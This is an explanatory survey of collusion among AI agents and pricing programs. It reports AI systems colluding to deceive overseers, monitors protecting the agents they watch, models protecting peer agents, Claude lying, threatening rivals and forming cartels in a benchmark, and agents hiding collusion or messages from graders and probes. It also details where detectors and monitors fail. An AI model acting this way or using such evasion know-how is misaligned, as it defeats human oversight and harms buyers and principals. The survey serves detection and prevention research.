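K. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and in a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, that collusion among AI systems has to meet conditions that developers can control. He disputes the view that advanced systems would always side with one another, which some researchers expect and which would make it pointless to use one system to check another. Systems that deceive people together must all expect the others to take part, and their stories must match, so a single honest answer can expose all the others. Collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows, as their training, knowledge and tasks become more varied, and as they have less memory and fewer ways to communicate.

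In Tirole's model, an agent that has to silence ten monitors instead of one can offer each at most 10, of which the monitor receives 6. Any monitor that would earn more than 6 by reporting the agent will report it. If each monitor independently has a 50 percent chance of keeping silent, all ten will keep silent in only about one case in 1,000.

Both calculations fail if the monitors have a common reason for silence. If they share the agent's goal, they will stay silent without payment, so the agent doesn't have to divide 100 among them. If all ten have the same blind spot in 20 percent of cases, adding more monitors with that blind spot can't bring the share of missed cases below 20 percent.

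Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently capable systems would find a common reason to collude. Twenty superintelligent systems with different goals could all do better by cooperating and leaving humans out. They might not need to negotiate, because each could predict what the others would do by reading their code.

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without communicating. *Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) proves this for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. Each can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting anything else, since any change makes the other program defect. But today's models consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, and a monitor usually can't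 verify which model it is watching. Copies of one model can guess what the others will do, as their identical choices show, but different systems have less basis for guessing.

Some evidence supports Drexler. Sellers with different goals had trouble keeping prices high in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed to learn a code from GPT-5.6 Sol. The July attack is a reason for caution about Drexler's claim that one honest system is enough, since none of about 1,200 agents alerted a human. But nearly all of them ran on one model, so they lacked the variety his argument requires. Anderson concludes from the attack that a monitor should ideally come from a different model family than the agents it watches, which he says is still unusual.

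The findings on correlated errors weaken Drexler's case more, because they suggest that systems from different companies are more alike than they look, and become more so as they improve. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a panel of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. But shared errors don't imply shared goals, and a monitor that misses something because of a blind spot is not colluding with the system it watches.

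Peer-preservation comes closer to what Yudkowsky describes, since models from six developers protected other agents without communicating with them. However, the models did not reason about any agent's code, and they protected humans in the same way. In the replication, larger Qwen models also tended to protect other agents less than smaller ones did, which would be unexpected if the behavior came from strategic ability. These findings do not rule out his argument, which concerns far more capable systems.

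A more direct test would have several different models separately review the same failing agent. If three models each protect it in half of all runs, and do so independently, all three will protect it in one run out of eight, and the principal will get at least one honest report in the other seven. If the same details lead all three to protect it, the principal will get no honest report in half of all runs.

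## Detecting collusion

An investigator who can't rely on a monitor to report honestly has to infer collusion from other evidence. A competition authority may have only published prices, while a company that runs its own agents can read their messages and the numbers inside their models. Better access generally allows a more accurate test, but every test also flags some innocent behavior. A test's detection rate, the share of colluding groups it flags, therefore means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of honest groups it flags.

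### Prices alone

In economics, a screen is a calculation that uses prices or bids to pick out suspicious markets. High prices are the most obvious thing to screen for, but they are weak evidence of collusion. Suppose an investigator sees all four sellers in Lee's market charging 1.60. If the cost is 1 per unit, they are capturing about half of the extra profit that a cartel could earn. But four competing sellers would also charge 1.60 if the cost were 1.27, or if the cost were 1 and their products seemed nearly twice as different to buyers. An investigator who knows neither the cost nor the buyers' tastes can't tell these cases apart.

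Other screens measure how much a price varies around its average and compare the result with other markets or earlier years. Colluding sellers have a reason to keep prices steady, because rivals could mistake any change for cheating. In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, both programs ended at constant prices in 65 percent of sessions, which a screen for unusual stability would have flagged. But competing sellers whose costs stay the same also have little reason to change their prices. The screen would also miss the sessions that ended in price cycles, and it would misclassify the price wars in Green and Porter's theory as competition.

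Sellers whose prices rise and fall together may be coordinating, or they may be reacting to the same news. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then. An investigator can remove the part of each price explained by shared costs and seasons, then check whether the rest still moves together. This works only if the investigator has thought of every shared cause. If sellers use the same demand forecast or language model, that is a shared cause that doesn't appear in public data.

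Sealed bids reveal more than shop prices do, because the full set of bids shows what a firm would have won with a different bid. In 2022, Chassang and co-authors published a test for procurement auctions, in which the lowest bidder gets the job. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes the test as based on what a firm would have earned if it had changed all its bids by the same percentage.

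Suppose a builder bids 100,000 dollars for each of 100 jobs and wins 20. The other bids show that it would have won 60 by bidding 2 percent less. If each job costs the builder 80,000 dollars, the lower bids would have raised its profit from 400,000 dollars to 1.08 million. The original bids make sense only if each job costs at least 97,000 dollars.

The investigator doesn't need to know the builder's costs, only to judge which costs are believable. A builder with a full order book might trigger the test without colluding, because another job would force it to pay for overtime or turn down other work. A builder that misjudged its rivals a few times would look much the same, so the test needs many auctions.

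### A seller's own records

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses one seller's prices and sales. It measures the seller's regret, defined here as how much more the seller could have earned with different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. A competing seller's regret should shrink towards zero as it learns, but a colluding seller's regret should persist because it repeatedly passes up profitable price cuts. A seller that holds back from price cuts to avoid retaliation also shows regret, because the calculation assumes that rivals wouldn't respond.

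The audit uses a strict measure called calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor finds the single replacement price that would have earned the most across all the rounds with the original price. Calibrated regret is the total gain from these replacements, divided by the number of rounds.

An example from the paper shows why the strict measure is necessary. Two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Under competition, the sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Now suppose the second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. The first seller's profit per buyer rises from 0.160 to 0.178, and the second's rises from 0.114 to 0.130.

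Ordinary regret, which compares a seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned, misses this collusion because that price would have earned the first seller only 0.177. Calibrated regret is calculated separately for each price the seller charged. The first seller would have earned another 0.019 per buyer by charging 0.52 instead of 0.66 each time.

The audit has five steps:

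1. In every round, the seller's program records the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it then drew and the quantity it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at every price. For the price charged, the auditor divides sales by the probability of that price, and for all other prices enters zero. If a program charges 0.60 in one round out of ten and then sells to 30 percent of buyers, that round counts as 300 percent and the other nine as zero, which averages out to the correct 30 percent.
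3. The auditor uses these estimates to calculate the calibrated regret.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every cost that seems plausible and keeps the lowest result.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error and passes the seller if the total is no higher than a fixed pass mark.

The auditor doesn't need the program's code or the rivals' prices, but the method assumes that the seller's cost stays constant and that charging more never increases sales. The program must also occasionally try every price at random, because otherwise the records would contain no data on the prices it avoids.

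The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. With k possible prices, T rounds, a lowest probability of π for any price and an accepted error rate of α, the margin of error is

k × highest price × (1/π + 1) × √(2 ln(2k² / α) / T).

Suppose a seller chooses among five prices up to 1 and picks one at random in 5 percent of rounds, so that π is 0.01. To catch the first seller in the example, the pass mark has to be below 0.019. With an α of 5 percent, the margin of error alone exceeds 0.019 until the records cover about 9.5 billion rounds, so even a seller with no regret would fail before then. Hartline and colleagues (2025) therefore consider the audit more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales, and leave reducing the data requirement as an open problem.

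That paper also drops the requirement that a seller try every price, which would exclude a shop that prefers 2.99 to 3.00. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the records. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.10 sells to 30 percent of buyers at 0.50 and to 24 percent at 0.66, and never tries 0.60. At 0.60 it could have sold to at most 30 percent, for a profit of 0.150 instead of the 0.134 it earns at 0.66. The auditor therefore counts up to 0.016 of regret, even if the seller would have sold to only 26 percent and earned less by switching. An honest seller can clear itself by occasionally trying 0.60.

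An innocent seller can also fail the audit if it doesn't try to maximize its profit. The two programs that priced the fruit-fly textbook at millions of dollars would fail badly, although nobody was colluding. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because programs that optimize profit are easy to get and a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use anything else. This seems reasonable for large online sellers, but less so for a small shop with a simple repricer. The audit also can't distinguish genuine collusion from spurious collusion, because the seller forgoes profit in both cases.

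The audit can miss collusion when the auditor doesn't know the seller's cost. If both sellers in the example always charge 0.66, the first has high regret at its true cost of 0.10. But if its cost were 0.38, 0.66 would be its best price, so the seller would pass whenever the auditor accepts 0.38 as plausible. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning sellers that had reached high prices. Their regret was high when the auditor used a narrow, accurate range of costs, but low when the range extended far above the true cost.

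An auditor who knows the sellers' costs should check every seller, because one seller can pass the audit even when prices are high, as in the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied. Sellers can't all have zero calibrated regret while prices remain above the competitive level. But the 2025 paper proves that they can all have zero ordinary regret at such prices, even if no seller has private information about buyers.

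### A working copy of the program

An investigator who has a working copy of a pricing program can test directly for a reward-punishment strategy. The investigator restores the copy to a moment when prices were high and forces a rival's price down for one round. A second copy, restored to the same moment, runs without the price cut. The difference between the prices the two copies then set is the program's response to the cut.

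Restoring a language agent to an earlier state is fairly simple, as Fish and colleagues showed by rewinding runs. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the investigator has to repeat the test many times.

The forced price cuts in the Q-learning experiment by Calvano and colleagues show that an auditor should check what sellers charged before a cut and whether they later return to that price. A lower price after the cut isn't enough to show collusion, since any sensible seller responds to a cheaper rival. In their two-seller market, a seller that considers only the current round does best at about 1.61 against a rival charging 1.78, and at about 1.54 against a rival charging 1.62. Programs that had settled at 1.78 also dropped to about 1.54 after a cut, as ordinary competitors would. Their behavior was suspicious because they had been charging 1.78 when 1.61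 would have earned more in that round, and because they went back to 1.78 afterwards.

The dip and recovery alone are weak evidence, so the auditor should also calculate whether the price cut was profitable for the rival, given the program's actual response. In the experiment, the cuts lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. This figure is not a detection rate, and an audit based on this test would also need a false-alarm rate, measured on programs known to compete. A shop that publicly promises to match any lower price might fail the test, even if it made the promise only to attract customers.

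Hartline and colleagues doubt that tests on simulated inputs can clear a pricing program of collusion. Real programs take in far more information than a tester can try out, and they may face situations in use that nobody simulated. A program could also behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Recreating real situations from a company's logs would reduce the problem of incomplete coverage, but not remove it. Reading the code is a poor alternative because it takes expert time, could expose trade secrets and reveals little when a neural network chooses the price.

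### Transcripts and AI judges

Messages between agents can show that they are colluding when prices alone are inconclusive, for example when the agents agree on minimum prices in plain English. Investigators usually ask a language model to rate how collusive the transcript looks.

The investigator needs a cutoff to use the rating. Ordinary teamwork can look suspicious, so a sensible way to choose the cutoff is to have the judge rate conversations from honest teams doing the same work, then set it to flag, say, 5 percent of them.

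A judge can also mistake talk about collusion for acting on it, as with the Kimi agents in Colosseum, whose plans gained them little. Coalition advantage is a useful check in such cases because it measures what the agents gained. Rose and colleagues combined evidence of what agents said and did when they labeled the data for their own detectors. They had a language model read each conversation, and they separately checked whether the colluding agents had all voted for the option they had been told to support.

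Judges can miss collusion when the messages look normal. In the card-counting test by Rose and colleagues, the judge missed 9 of 20 colluding runs even with examples to learn from. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that agents told to look for a partner sometimes find one in ordinary discussion without a monitor noticing.

The judge may also share the agents' blind spots, or come to see events from their point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's investigation. A second judge from a different model family would help only with mistakes that the two judges don't share.

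### The models' internal states

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An investigator with access to these can train a probe, a simple classifier that learns which patterns go with a certain kind of behavior. Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test whether probes can detect collusion.

The probes were trained on committee meetings in which four agents discuss a choice between two options and then vote. In half of the 100 runs, some of the agents have instructions to steer the vote and first plan how to do so in a private channel. The scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law. The probes give an agent a higher score when its activations resemble those of the colluding agents. A similar probe trained to separate two random groups of honest agents did little better than guessing, which suggests that the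 original probes weren't just picking up chance differences.

The next step is to combine the four agents' results into one verdict on the group. Suppose the agents score 2.1, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.2. One detector takes the highest score, 2.1. Another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two, which gives 1.95 − 0.25 = 1.7. If the second agent scored 0.3 instead, the first detector would still give 2.1, but the other would fall to 0.95. Which detector works better depends on whether collusion makes one agent stand out or several. Rose and colleagues found that no detector was best everywhere.

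Most results are given as an AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. On new committee meetings, the best detector reached 1.00 for all four models tested. Without further training, the best detector for each model also reached 0.99 or 1.00 on the card-counting games.

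The detectors did worse in six other new settings, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and slanted news reports. They still did clearly better than chance, but a deployed detector has to keep false alarms rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best detector found only 38 percent of colluding runs in these settings, compared with all colluding runs in the card games.

The perfect result in the card games comes from only 20 colluding and 20 honest runs. A detector that wrongly flags 14 percent of honest games would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 20. The experiment shows that the two groups differ clearly, but it can't establish a false-alarm rate as low as 1 percent.

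It is also unclear what the probes detect. The colluding agents in the training data had instructions to collude and had just held a private conversation, while the honest agents had neither. A probe might respond partly to these differences and so flag honest agents that had a good reason to talk privately.

To test this, Rose and colleagues used an environment where nobody tells the agents to collude. Two agents check each other's work over ten rounds, but a software bug limits how much they can send, so neither gets enough information to check properly. Some approve the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, and the detectors had much more trouble with them:

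| Detector | What it uses | AUROC without instructions to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted concatenation | All agents' activations, ordered by score | 0.73 |
| Activation alignment | How similar the agents' activations are | 0.64 |
| Deception split | Gap between the higher and lower scores | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry probe | Average and spread of the scores | 0.50 |
| Peak suspicion | Highest single score | 0.49 |

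Three of the five did no better than guessing. Transcripts were little help either, since the agents openly described coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds, according to a Claude Sonnet 5 judge.

This count may be weaker evidence of hidden collusion than it first appears. A round counted as collusive if at least one agent behaved that way, and an agent that approved work without enough information could simply have been careless. Rose and colleagues say they need further analysis to tell deliberate collusion from poor judgment. If most of the 229 cases were carelessness, neither the silence in the transcripts nor the low scores would be surprising.

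Collusion is also harder to detect when agents know they are being monitored. In a follow-up study that Rose and colleagues cite, the probes still mostly ranked colluding runs above honest ones, but a detector with a fixed cutoff could miss many more of the colluding runs.

### Agents that belong to different firms

Probes work only for someone who can read the activations of every agent involved. On a shared marketplace, each company can inspect its own agents but not anyone else's. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) presents a method for this situation. It uses only the agents' messages, their use of software tools and the timing of both, all of which an outsider can record, and it can work with an incomplete record.

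Suppose that several suppliers' agents bid for contracts on one platform, and some of them have secretly agreed who will win each round. The method looks for five kinds of evidence:

- The wording of an agent's messages predicts who will win.
- The results depend on which agent is which. The investigator shuffles the agents' names many times and checks whether the real pattern stands out from the shuffled ones.
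- The agents' choice of words differs from what is normal for the task.
- Their messages or actions follow an unusual rhythm.
- They use tools in an unusual order or with unusual inputs.

A classifier combines the five into one score. To set the cutoff, the investigator scores episodes known to be honest and picks a level that only a small, accepted share of them exceeds. With 1,000 honest episodes and an accepted false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about ten would score above the cutoff. The investigator therefore needs many honest episodes, which may be hard to get when other companies own the agents.

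Honest bidders can produce the same evidence. A supplier that mentions spare capacity will probably bid low and win, so its wording predicts the result. A supplier with a warehouse nearby will keep winning local contracts, and the pattern will disappear when the investigator shuffles the names. Agents that run on the same model may also have similar wording and timing. The honest episodes used to set the cutoff should include such cases, or the real false-alarm rate will be higher than planned.

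How well the method works is unknown. Ghanem describes a full set of experiments but labels every number in the results as an illustrative placeholder, so there are no measured error rates.

The paper does prove a limit that applies to any detector working from the same record. It builds on Cachin's distance between messages with and without hidden content. With that distance, ε, in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of these),

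detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε / 2).

In the earlier example of the agent that ended its notes with "Best wishes" slightly too often, the distance was 0.029 bits, or 0.020 natural units, so the square root is about 0.10. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent can therefore catch at most about 11 percent of the notes with a hidden message when judging them one at a time. If it sees only a quarter of the agents' messages, its advantage over guessing is at most half as large. The limit disappears for long records. After 100 independent notes, the formula allows a detection rate of 100 percent but doesn't guarantee that any detector will achieve it.

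### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 groups collude, and a detector catches 90 percent of the colluding groups but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 9 colluding groups and about 50 honest ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are real. If 300 of the 1,000 groups colluded, about 88 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

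Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a larger share of alarms real, but the detector usually misses more collusion. The best NARCBench detector in the six harder settings caught 38 percent of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Among the same 1,000 groups, it would flag about 10 honest groups and about 4 of the 10 colluding ones, missing the other 6. The share of alarms that are real would nearly double to 28 percent.

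An investigator can instead treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely. If a second detector with the same error rates checks the 59 groups flagged by the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will flag about 8 colluding groups and 2 or 3 honest ones, so more than three quarters of its alarms will be real. A price screen followed by a review of the messages might come close to this result because the two checks use different evidence, but two AI judges reading the same transcript probably wouldn't.

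Investigators can also collect evidence from the same group over time. Rose and colleagues describe a method for this, though they haven't yet tested it on a large scale. In its simplest form, each group starts with a score of 1. After every interaction, the investigator multiplies the score by the probability of the new evidence if the group is colluding, divided by its probability if the group is honest. For an honest group, the chance that the score reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts.

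If each interaction with a colluding group is 1.5 times as likely under collusion as under honest behavior, the score passes 1,000 after 18 interactions. Of the 1,000 groups, all ten colluding groups would eventually trigger an alarm, along with about one honest group.

The guarantee holds only if the investigator knows how honest groups behave. If the detector counts an innocent habit as evidence of collusion, such as two agents always dividing up their work in private, the score will rise a little with every interaction until the group triggers an alarm.

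## Preventing collusion by design

Detectors miss some collusion and wrongly flag some honest groups, so designers also try to prevent agents from colluding. To collude, rival sellers need a reason to keep their prices high, a way to notice price cuts and a way to punish them. Some groups also need a channel for reaching an agreement, and members that won't report one another. A designer can weaken each of these conditions, but agents use the same channels, memories and information for useful cooperation.

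The options also depend on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three cases. A company that runs all the agents can change any of them. Companies whose agents share a marketplace have to follow common rules. On the open internet nobody is in charge, so protection depends on public infrastructure and collective action.

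### Prohibitions and fines

The cheapest measure is to tell agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared this with outside enforcement in the two-good market that Lin and colleagues had used, where firms collude by leaving one good to each other. They tested three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each of three conditions:

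- With no rule, the agents' only goal was long-run profit.
- With a prohibition, the prompt also banned collusion, market division and output restriction, and said that someone might monitor the agents.
- With enforcement, a separate program checked every round for signs such as concentration and specialization. It could issue a warning, take 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, or suspend the firm. Regular notices told each firm its status and how to improve it.

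The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialization and concentration exceeded the competitive level. With the costs Lin and colleagues used, a competing firm puts about 64 percent of its output into the good it makes more cheaply. A run gets the highest grade, severe, if a firm puts more than about 84 percent into one good.

| Condition | Average grade | Severe runs |
|---|---|---|
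| No rule | 3.10 | 50% |
| Prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforcement | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the average grade for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the average for all six pairs.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that the prohibition failed because breaking it had no consequences, so dividing the market was as profitable as before. The wording may also have contributed, since the same text told each firm to choose the quantities that maximized its own profit. A firm that concentrates on its cheaper good may appear to be doing that.

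Enforcement deters a profit-seeking agent if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion.

In this market, each firm earns 1,444 per round by competing and 1,800 if each has a monopoly in one good, so collusion earns each firm an extra 356. A fine of 35 percent takes 630 from a colluding firm, which is enough to deter collusion if the program imposes it in at least 56 percent of colluding rounds. If the fine takes the whole profit, the program needs to impose it in only 20 percent of those rounds. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make competing less profitable too. If the program also fined competing firms their whole profit in 10 percent of rounds, it would have to catch collusion in 28 percent of the rounds where it occurs.

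The experiment doesn't show that the threat of a fine is enough. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Its notices also advised firms to diversify, and it checked for much the same features that determined the grades. The agents may simply have learned which mix of goods would not trigger it. A condition with notices but no fines would help separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines. Total profit fell by 16 percent compared with no rule, but some of that drop was the fines themselves, so it is unclear how much buyers gained.

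*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-seller experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1. Without any intervention, prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first instruction and 29 percent with the second. A warning in the prompt reduced the overcharge but did not remove it. A penalty based on expected damages brought prices under the first instruction close to the competitive level. Adding another active participant to the market had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level, which is lower than a regulator would normally want.

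The penalty follows an argument by the economist Joseph Harrington. A fixed fine is the same at any price, so a cartel that has accepted the risk gains nothing by charging less. Damages grow with the overcharge, so with a 10 percent chance of detection and triple damages, every dollar of overcharge costs the sellers 30 cents on average.

Penalties can also work on simpler programs. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) adds a penalty to Q-learning. Collusion nearly disappeared when the penalty was large, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026).

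### Rewarding price cuts with visibility

A marketplace can make price cuts more profitable without first deciding who is colluding. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that make cheaper products more visible to buyers.

Under the simplest rule, buyers see only a fixed number of the cheapest products. Suppose that the platform shows two of the four products in Lee's market. If the sellers compete, at least three of them cut their prices to cost to win a place. If they collude, they lower their price only from 2.05 to 1.93, which doesn't make up for the smaller choice. Buyers' surplus per round is then:

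| | All four products visible | Two cheapest visible |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| Sellers collude | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The rule therefore backfires if a cartel survives it, and it does little to break one up. An undercutter gains more because buyers are certain to see its product, but its rivals can punish it harder by driving its profit to zero. For collusion to last in this market, sellers must put a weight w of at least 0.59 on the next round, up only slightly from 0.56 without the rule.

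A more complicated rule protects a seller that undercuts its rivals in later rounds too. The platform keeps sending that seller extra buyers as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a small margin. To take those buyers back, rivals would have to charge much less, which is expensive for them too. In theory, this makes collusion unsustainable even for extremely patient sellers.

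Both rules lowered prices in tests with Q-learning programs. In the working-paper version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) report that the simple rule sometimes raised buyers' surplus by more than 35 percent but sometimes reduced it. The more complicated rule sometimes raised it by more than 75 percent. These figures are among the best results, not averages. The rule also has a drawback, since it can hide a product that some buyers would have paid more for.

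*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) tests another way to protect undercutters. A market operator collects temporary commitments from buyers and offers them to sellers that charge a low enough price, so an undercutter keeps some of its customers while its rivals retaliate. After retraining under this rule, the programs charged 1.565 on average instead of 1.646, which closed about 47 percent of the collusion gap.

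Platforms often don't know what price is fair, because they can't see sellers' costs. If a platform hides every product above a fixed price, a low limit shuts out sellers with high costs, while a high limit lets sellers with low costs overcharge. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) describes a platform that learns a rule in which the limit depends on the prices both sellers submit.

### Platforms that profit from high prices

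A platform may not want lower prices. In Lee's market, sellers together earn about 20 percent more revenue under joint monopoly than under competition, but sell 22 percent fewer units. A platform that takes a percentage of revenue therefore earns more from a cartel, while one that charges a fixed fee per sale earns less. Courthoud (2021) likewise argues in *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* that a platform's effect on collusion depends on how it charges sellers.

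Reduced visibility can punish a seller for cutting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023), a recommender system maximizes the platform's revenue. When one seller cuts its price below the collusive level, showing its product brings in less revenue, so the system shows the other sellers' products more. The seller loses customers and has a reason to return to the collusive price. The recommender therefore enforces that price even if the sellers' own programs never retaliate.

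Well-meant advice can also harm buyers. In simulations by Hickok (2024), a platform that recommended prices to sellers' pricing programs reduced average buyers' surplus by 31 percent. Independent software suppliers have a similar conflict of interest. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that they may steer clients away from price wars, because more profitable clients keep paying their subscriptions. Fish and colleagues found that a note advising against a price war raised the prices a language agent chose, so a similar warning in a pricing tool could also raise prices.

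### Slower prices and hidden prices

A regulator or platform could also limit how often sellers change their prices. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) argues that collusion is inevitable when two sellers use programs that respond quickly to each other, since a seller who undercuts the other has little time to profit. Delaying the rival's response gives that seller longer to profit.

But the delay would have to be very long to matter to a patient firm. If all sellers can change their prices only once a week, a price cut lasts at least a week, but so does the punishment that follows, and the firm values next week's profit almost as much as this week's. A limit might work better against programs that learn by trial and error, because they would have fewer rounds to learn in. It could backfire if it slowed only some sellers, because Brown and MacKay found that prices rise when sellers differ in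 speed.

Hiding rivals' prices makes cheating harder to detect, but not always by much. If one seller in Lee's market makes the most profitable undercut, each of its rivals loses about half its sales. As long as demand is steady, they will notice without seeing the price. Hiding prices should work better when sales vary a lot for other reasons. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) cites simulations in which an imperfect view of rivals' actions modestly weakened collusion but did not end it.

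Shops can't easily hide prices from competitors while showing them to customers, but a narrower restriction may harm buyers less. In a container shipping case that Idowu and colleagues describe, the European Commission made companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future price increases. Customers could not buy at those prices, but competitors could use the announcements to coordinate.

### Channels, memory and variety

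A company that runs its own team of agents can change much more than prices. Idowu and colleagues translate methods used against human cartels into rules for such systems, mostly as proposals. Experiments with AI agents bear on some of them:

| Measure | What it weakens | Evidence from AI agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the agents' channels | Reaching an agreement | Tested: sellers in double auctions colluded more when they could exchange messages | Agents can't share findings or divide up work |
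| Remove memory of earlier rounds | Punishing cheats and learning codes | Tested: Q-learning sellers without memory earned little more than under competition | GPT-4 found the monopoly price less often without its notes |
| Give agents delayed or summarized feedback | Noticing price cuts | Partly tested: summaries reduced the overcharge among language agents | Agents react more slowly to real changes in demand |
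| Use different models | Making the same choice without talking | Tested, with inconsistent results | The company has more systems to test and maintain |
| Change partners or hide identities | Building lasting relationships | Proposed | Honest agents can't build a reputation |

Mixing models is the least dependable of the tested measures. Lee found that it does not by itself reduce collusion, and the results from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues agree. With no rule, their mixed pairs averaged a grade of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs running on one model. This doesn't refute Drexler's case for diversity, which also relies on differences in knowledge and tasks.

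Some measures against collusion interfere with others. An agent without a communication channel can't report collusion, and one that changes identity can escape a penalty for earlier behavior. Even if agents have stable identities, a developer can change a banned agent slightly and return it to the market as a new one. Removing shared memory could destroy evidence unless the company keeps a separate log that the agents can't read.

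### Rewards for reporting

Competition authorities often break up cartels by offering leniency, which lets the first member that confesses escape punishment. In a European cartel of truck makers, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros this way, according to Idowu and colleagues. They propose similar rewards for AI agents.

Leniency works by making members afraid that someone else will confess first. Suppose that each seller in Lee's market has a w of 0.95, so that continued collusion is worth about 2.4 more than competition. If one seller reports the cartel, the collusion ends and every other seller pays a fine of 10. A seller that expects a rival to report with probability x gets

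2.4 × (1 − x) − 10x

from staying silent, compared with 0 from reporting first. It does better to report if x is above about 19 percent. Without any such fear, immunity alone offers it nothing, and the authority would have to pay a reward of more than 2.4. Copies of one model might also correctly expect each other to stay silent, which would stop the race before it began.

Another version protects sellers that cut their prices instead of those that confess. In a 2023 proposal by Banerjee, the market operator promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. If the sellers believe the promise, they all cut their prices at once, nobody retaliates and the operator pays nothing. The order-book rule protects undercutters similarly, and its test on deep-learning programs supports this approach more than it supports rewarding confessions.

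Confessions by AI agents raise further problems. Agents could falsely accuse competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Other agents could punish the one that reported. A pricing program that has learned to keep prices high may have nothing to confess, because it has no concept of collusion. Idowu and colleagues also propose separate whistleblower agents that earn a reward only for detecting collusion. These agents would have no share in the cartel's profit, but someone would need to check their reports, because the reward could encourage false ones.

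### What training encourages

Developers could try to train agents not to collude, but training an agent to behave well in one way may encourage other bad behavior. Anderson described this trade-off for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026.

Training agents for teamwork may teach them to defer to a group. The evidence is that agents obeyed one another in the July attack, and OpenAI attributes this obedience partly to subagent training. It is plausible that more deference makes large-scale collusion more likely, but this is still conjecture. Anderson is also concerned that agents rewarded for short messages will develop ways of communicating that people can't easily read, which is likewise plausible but unproven. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution could avoid some of this deference, but Anderson expects that it would encourage agents to claim credit for others' work and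 hide how they did their own.

The evidence against competitive training is stronger. After Anthropic introduced training to help Claude resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this behavior to the combination of that training and some business-specific training. When it trained Opus 4.8 without either, the behavior disappeared. This suggests that training can cause cartels, but it doesn't show which of the two kinds was responsible. It is not known whether more training of this sort would lead to more extreme behavior.

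Developers might add an AI grader that penalizes collusion. Anderson warns that if collusion still earns a high reward, agents may learn to hide it from the grader or help each other hide it. The coin-flip experiment by Skaf and colleagues is evidence that penalties can teach a single model to hide what is penalized, but Anderson's prediction about groups of agents remains a conjecture.

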